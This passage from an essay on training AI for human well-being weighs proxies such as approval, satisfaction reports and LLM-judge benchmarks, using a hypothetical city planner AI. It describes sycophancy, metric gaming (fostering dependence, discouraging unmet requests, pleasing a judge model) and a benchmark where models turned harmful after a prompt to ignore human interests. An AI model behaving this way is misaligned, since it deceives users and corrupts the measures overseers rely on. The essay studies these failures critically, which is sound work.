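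To guard against this, the city could keep the legal and technical means to change the objective, and make each requirement lapse unless the council renews it after consulting residents. Kanwal and Tran separate a system's actions from the way it presents information and asks questions. The council could control the second directly by writing the residents' surveys itself and making sure the planner neither briefs the councillors nor chooses whom they hear from. Comparing the answers of long-term users with those of new residents might reveal some of the planner's influence, though the two groups would differ in other ways too.

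Easy revision puts people who depend on the floor at risk. If a simple majority can change it, the other residents can vote away Tom's right to company. Requiring a unanimous council vote instead would let one member preserve a mistake for decades. The city could make the floor easier to raise than to lower, but raising it also takes carers from somebody, and a future council may no longer be able to provide what an earlier one promised.

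## Whether well-being can be measured well enough to train on

A planner that learns by trial and error needs a score for every schedule it tries, usually long before anyone knows how the schedule has affected people's lives, whereas a council that reviews the floor every few years can visit residents and discuss what it finds. As van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues point out in *Positive AI* (2024), well-being changes slowly while engineers adjust AI systems quickly. A change in someone's well-being is also hard to trace to one feature of a system. If Tom is happier in June than he was in January, the reason could be the new visiting schedule, his new hearing aid or the weather.

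The planner therefore has to learn from a proxy that is available sooner. Each of the main proxies fits some theories of well-being better than others, and a system can raise any of them without improving anyone's life.

| Signal | What it leaves out | How a system could raise it without helping | Theory it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an answer or a visit | Later effects, and effects on other people | Flattery and easy agreement | A desire theory that counts present desires |
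| Reports of life satisfaction | Facts the person doesn't know, and changes she has got used to | Lowering her expectations | Hedonism or a desire theory, depending on the question |
| Behaviour, such as how often people return | Why they return | Making them dependent | A desire theory that infers desires from choices |
| Outcomes, such as health or a finished project | Anything nobody recorded | Serving people who would have done well anyway | An objective list |
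| Scores from another AI model | What happened to any actual person | Learning what the judging model likes | Whichever theory is in the scoring rules |

### Approval and its side effects

Developers train chatbots largely on approval, because it is quick and cheap to collect. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, accept training on approval for tasks such as coding, where people can judge success at once, but not for advice about people's lives. In their example, someone keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable the first time. After several weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, but a rater who saw one reply at a time would have no reason to mark any of them down.

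Training on approval also encourages sycophancy, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. An assistant can tell Arthur that a quarrel with his brother sounds painful without agreeing that his brother was wrong. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Cheng and colleagues found that models endorse questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models made users more dependent on them and less inclined to act for others' benefit. Sycophancy is a particular problem for an objective that covers everyone, because a sycophantic answer to Arthur also harms his brother, who never rates it.

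The position paper's conference abstract also says that leading models are about 40% more likely to reinforce incorrect beliefs than models not trained on human feedback. This figure deserves less weight than the other findings because the full paper doesn't repeat it.

Developers can't tell from users' complaints how much a model should agree with people either. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models flatter people too much, but users have also complained when a model seemed cold. Anderson and colleagues think part of the trouble is that one assistant has to play several roles. They want to let users choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly, and the user could overrule it. A coach would suit Vera, who knows she skips her exercises, but Elsie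 probably wouldn't choose one because she doesn't think she needs anything.

Researchers can correct some faults in approval ratings by collecting them more carefully. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes 119,890 judgements of 28 models by 23,404 people from different demographic groups, who rated different qualities separately. Sampling this broadly makes it less likely that an unrepresentative group of enthusiasts decides which model looks best. But the participants rated only the models and did not report what happened in their own lives afterwards.

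Asking people how they feel after a conversation comes a little closer to measuring well-being. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot improved people's momentary well-being, but Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow personal advice from AI without their well-being improving. These findings can both be true, since a pleasant conversation may have no lasting effect. Training a system only on the momentary measure would reward it for keeping people talking.

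Data on behaviour is even easier to collect. Van der Maden and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in 2018 that well-being should be the goal of AI. But a platform's logs mostly record what people click and how long they stay. Companies that charge by use or set targets for keeping users also earn more when people continue, even when those people would be better off stopping. A more ambitious target doesn't necessarily solve this. If the city counted every conversation of more than ten minutes as meaningful company, it would count arguments too.

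### Waiting to see how things turn out

Anderson and colleagues want developers to contact willing users days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers could ask whether users regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal, or use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate systems and, if the measures proved valid, later use them for training.

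The answers would still be imperfect. People get used to improvements, so their reported satisfaction may return to its old level even though they can now do much more. Users who reply may differ from those who don't. Anderson and colleagues also accept that following people over time could invade their privacy, and want companies to collect as little data as possible.

Detecting small effects would also take a large number of survey responses. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and one version of an assistant raises the average by 0.1 more than another. A study would need about 6,300 people using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. That study would compare only two versions, whereas training adjusts a model thousands of times.

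Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to give a system more frequent feedback. The first, which takes the fewest resources, is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The second, which takes more resources, is to train another model to predict, from the conversation so far, how things will turn out. The third, which takes the most, is to compare whole series of conversations and favour those that end with less regret.

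The second way can work without changing what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose Vera is deciding whether to move in with her sister, and the predictor starts with a 40% chance that she will be content with her decision a year later. The assistant asks what she would miss, and the prediction rises to 55%. Then it changes the subject, and the prediction falls to 50%. The assistant earns 0.15 for the question and loses 0.05 for changing the subject. If Vera turns out to be content, the final score is 1, and the assistant earns the remaining 0.5. The rewards add up to 0.6, the final score minus the starting prediction of 0.4. Since the assistant can't affect the starting prediction, these rewards favour the same behaviour as a single reward at the end.

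If Vera never answers the follow-up, engineers might use the last prediction in place of the real outcome. The assistant could then score well by ending conversations in a way that raises the prediction. Anderson and colleagues point out that the method helps only with timing, because somebody still has to choose the outcome. Vera's contentment, her health and her independence might each favour a different decision about her sister.

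According to Anderson and colleagues, existing approaches to alignment do not make long-term well-being a target of training. Their paper proposes a way to do this but reports no system trained that way. The available studies therefore show problems with training on approval, but they don't show that training on later outcomes would work better.

### Asking another model for a score

Researchers can use a language model to score thousands of answers without waiting to see how the answers affect anyone's life. Several groups have used this method to build benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and a developer could train a system on the same scores.

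*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions have a fixed correct answer. The rest are requests for advice, and language models told to act as experts, such as financial professionals, score the replies. Each tested model gets three scores per dimension: one for correct answers, one for advice on that subject, and one for how well its advice on other subjects handles that dimension when a judge considers it relevant.

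Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores with a geometric mean so that a high score on one dimension can't easily make up for a low score on another. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. In the first round of tests, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models, with 72 out of 100. No model reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

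o3 scored only 43 for faith. It got 74 for factual questions about religion, 43 for advice about faith, and 25 for how it handled faith in advice on other subjects. Without the faith dimension, its overall score would be 78. The top three models would stay in the same order, so including faith makes all three look worse but doesn't change which one looks best.

Including faith is open to dispute. Hilliard and colleagues took the other six dimensions from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial stability because it may help sustain the rest. He considers belonging to a religious community a pathway to flourishing but not a component of it.

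Hilliard and colleagues made faith a separate dimension partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active church community tend to flourish more. But that finding fits VanderWeele's view that religion is a pathway to flourishing. Their better argument is that many religious people consider communion with God central to a good life. That is true of the nun, but it's not clear why an assistant should lose points for how it handles faith when it advises Arthur. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) explicitly takes its standard from one religion.

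What the benchmark measures depends on its questions as much as its dimensions. Many of the questions come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and moral reasoning, and Hilliard and colleagues say the mix mainly reflects what was available. A model can know a lot of anatomy and still give Tom poor advice. Scores also differ between parts of the benchmark. GPT-4o mini got 6% of the multiple-choice questions on character right but scored 85% for its advice on character. It was also one of the judges. Guessing should get about 25% of four-choice questions right, so part of the gap may come from how the test was run.

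*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests how models behave over a whole conversation. One language model plays a teenager or an adult for six turns, and another judges whether the tested model showed a particular good behaviour or avoided a particular harmful one. Each of the benchmark's 809 metrics covers one such behaviour. In 48,540 conversations with ten models, the models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. The scenarios give the simulated users adversarial goals, so the second figure does not estimate how often ordinary users come to harm.

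A majority of the human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement. This seems good enough for comparing models that differ a lot. Training on the judge's scores is riskier, because the judge and the expert majority disagreed in one case in six, and a system could learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly but experts would not.

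Each metric also depends on a view about what is good for people. ImpactBench counts guiding a student towards her own solution as good, and doing the task for her without teaching her anything as bad. This makes sense for a student, but Vera may just want someone to fill in a form so she can get to the chess club. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about such criteria, including where affirmation becomes flattery. They publish the metrics and transcripts, and let outside experts propose new metrics. They also say researchers still need to connect the behaviours with validated outcomes in people's lives.

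A good score may also depend on the instructions a model receives. Building Humane Technology tested 15 models with its HumaneBench, which has 800 scenarios based on eight principles (Rumage, 2025). According to the news site ForkLog, the models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% of them began to act harmfully after a simple prompt to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 remained prosocial. The city would therefore have to test the planner with its supplier's actual instructions, and retest it whenever the supplier changed them.

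In *Can AI Be Humane?*, Building Humane Tech says it hopes HumaneBench will become the standard for measuring "how AI feels to humans". If it did, developers would have a strong reason to train for it, and scores could then rise without any improvement in people's lives.

### What holds across countries

A list of goods would seem less arbitrary if the same things were associated with a good life everywhere. The Global Flourishing Study follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries over several years. Hilliard and colleagues report that, on average across the countries, life satisfaction and happiness were highest among people who were older, married, retired or better educated, and those who attended religious services more than once a week. Regular attendance in childhood was also associated with higher well-being in adulthood. Laukkonen and colleagues write that social connection and childhood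 experience are widely important, but that the trade-offs between different parts of flourishing depend on context.

An average across 22 countries can hide countries where the pattern is weak or reversed. The results are also correlations, and happier people may be more likely to marry or to keep going to church. A planner that treated the averages as instructions might encourage Arthur to marry and go to church. The results mostly concern how satisfied people say they are, so an objective list theorist could accept all of them and still deny that they show what is good for people.

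The study is more useful for setting a minimum standard of well-being than for ranking lives. If social connection matters in very different countries, the city has a good reason to guarantee Tom some company. The residents can still decide whether to provide a weekly visitor or a lift into town.

### Measuring floors and options instead

A floor requires less measurement than a score for well-being. To keep Tom's home warm enough, the city needs a thermometer and a minimum temperature, but it doesn't need to know how much each extra degree improves his life. Food and visits are almost as easy to check. Company is harder because Tom could have a visitor every day and still be lonely. The city would have to ask him whether he is lonely as well as count the visits.

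Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power doesn't require asking people how satisfied they are, but it is only as accurate as the robot's models of the world and of how people make decisions. If those models wrongly treat someone as able to use a booking app, the measure will count trips that person has no way to arrange.

The calculation also grows very quickly. Suppose the planner describes Vera's situation with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether she is at home, which gives about a million possible combinations. If each combination is both a possible situation and a possible goal, the planner must calculate about a trillion capabilities for her alone. In a city, it would have to estimate them from a much smaller sample, as neural networks trained to estimate versions of empowerment already do.

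But empowerment is a poor substitute for the power to attain goals, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They connect the two through what they call goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

$$B \le \text{goal revelation} \le \text{empowerment}$$

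where $B$ is a lower bound that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. If a person can reliably attain many different goals, her empowerment must therefore be high. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose an engineer rewires the lift with eight buttons so that each button reliably leads to a different wrong floor, and passengers go on pressing the number they want. Empowerment is still 3 bits, and an observer who knows the wiring can still tell where everyone wanted to go, but nobody gets there.

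Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the three quantities in randomly generated environments where each person acts only once. The quantities tended to rise together, but their highest values fell on the same state only about half the time. So even an accurate estimate of empowerment in a large system could lead the planner to the wrong choice.

They also propose a measure that engineers can calculate from records of a system in use, without a full world model. It compares how often people attain the goals they pursue, $p$, with how often they would do so by chance, $q$:

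$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose Tom asks equally often for meals, baths, company and lifts into town, and always gets what he asks for. If someone shuffled his requests, a quarter would still match what he got, so $p$ is 1, $q$ is 0.25 and the result is 2 bits. Now suppose the planner gives him nothing when he asks for a lift. Then $p$ falls to 0.75, $q$ to about 0.19 and the result to 1.07 bits, so the city can see that something has gone wrong.

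If Tom then gives up asking for lifts, the records contain only three kinds of request, all of them successful. The measure rises to 1.58 bits, although he still can't get into town. A planner trained to raise this number could do so by discouraging requests that it fails to meet. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the measure to monitor how much power users keep, and don't claim that any of their quantities is a safe objective by itself. The city could use it as a warning if someone also asks Tom which requests he has given up making.
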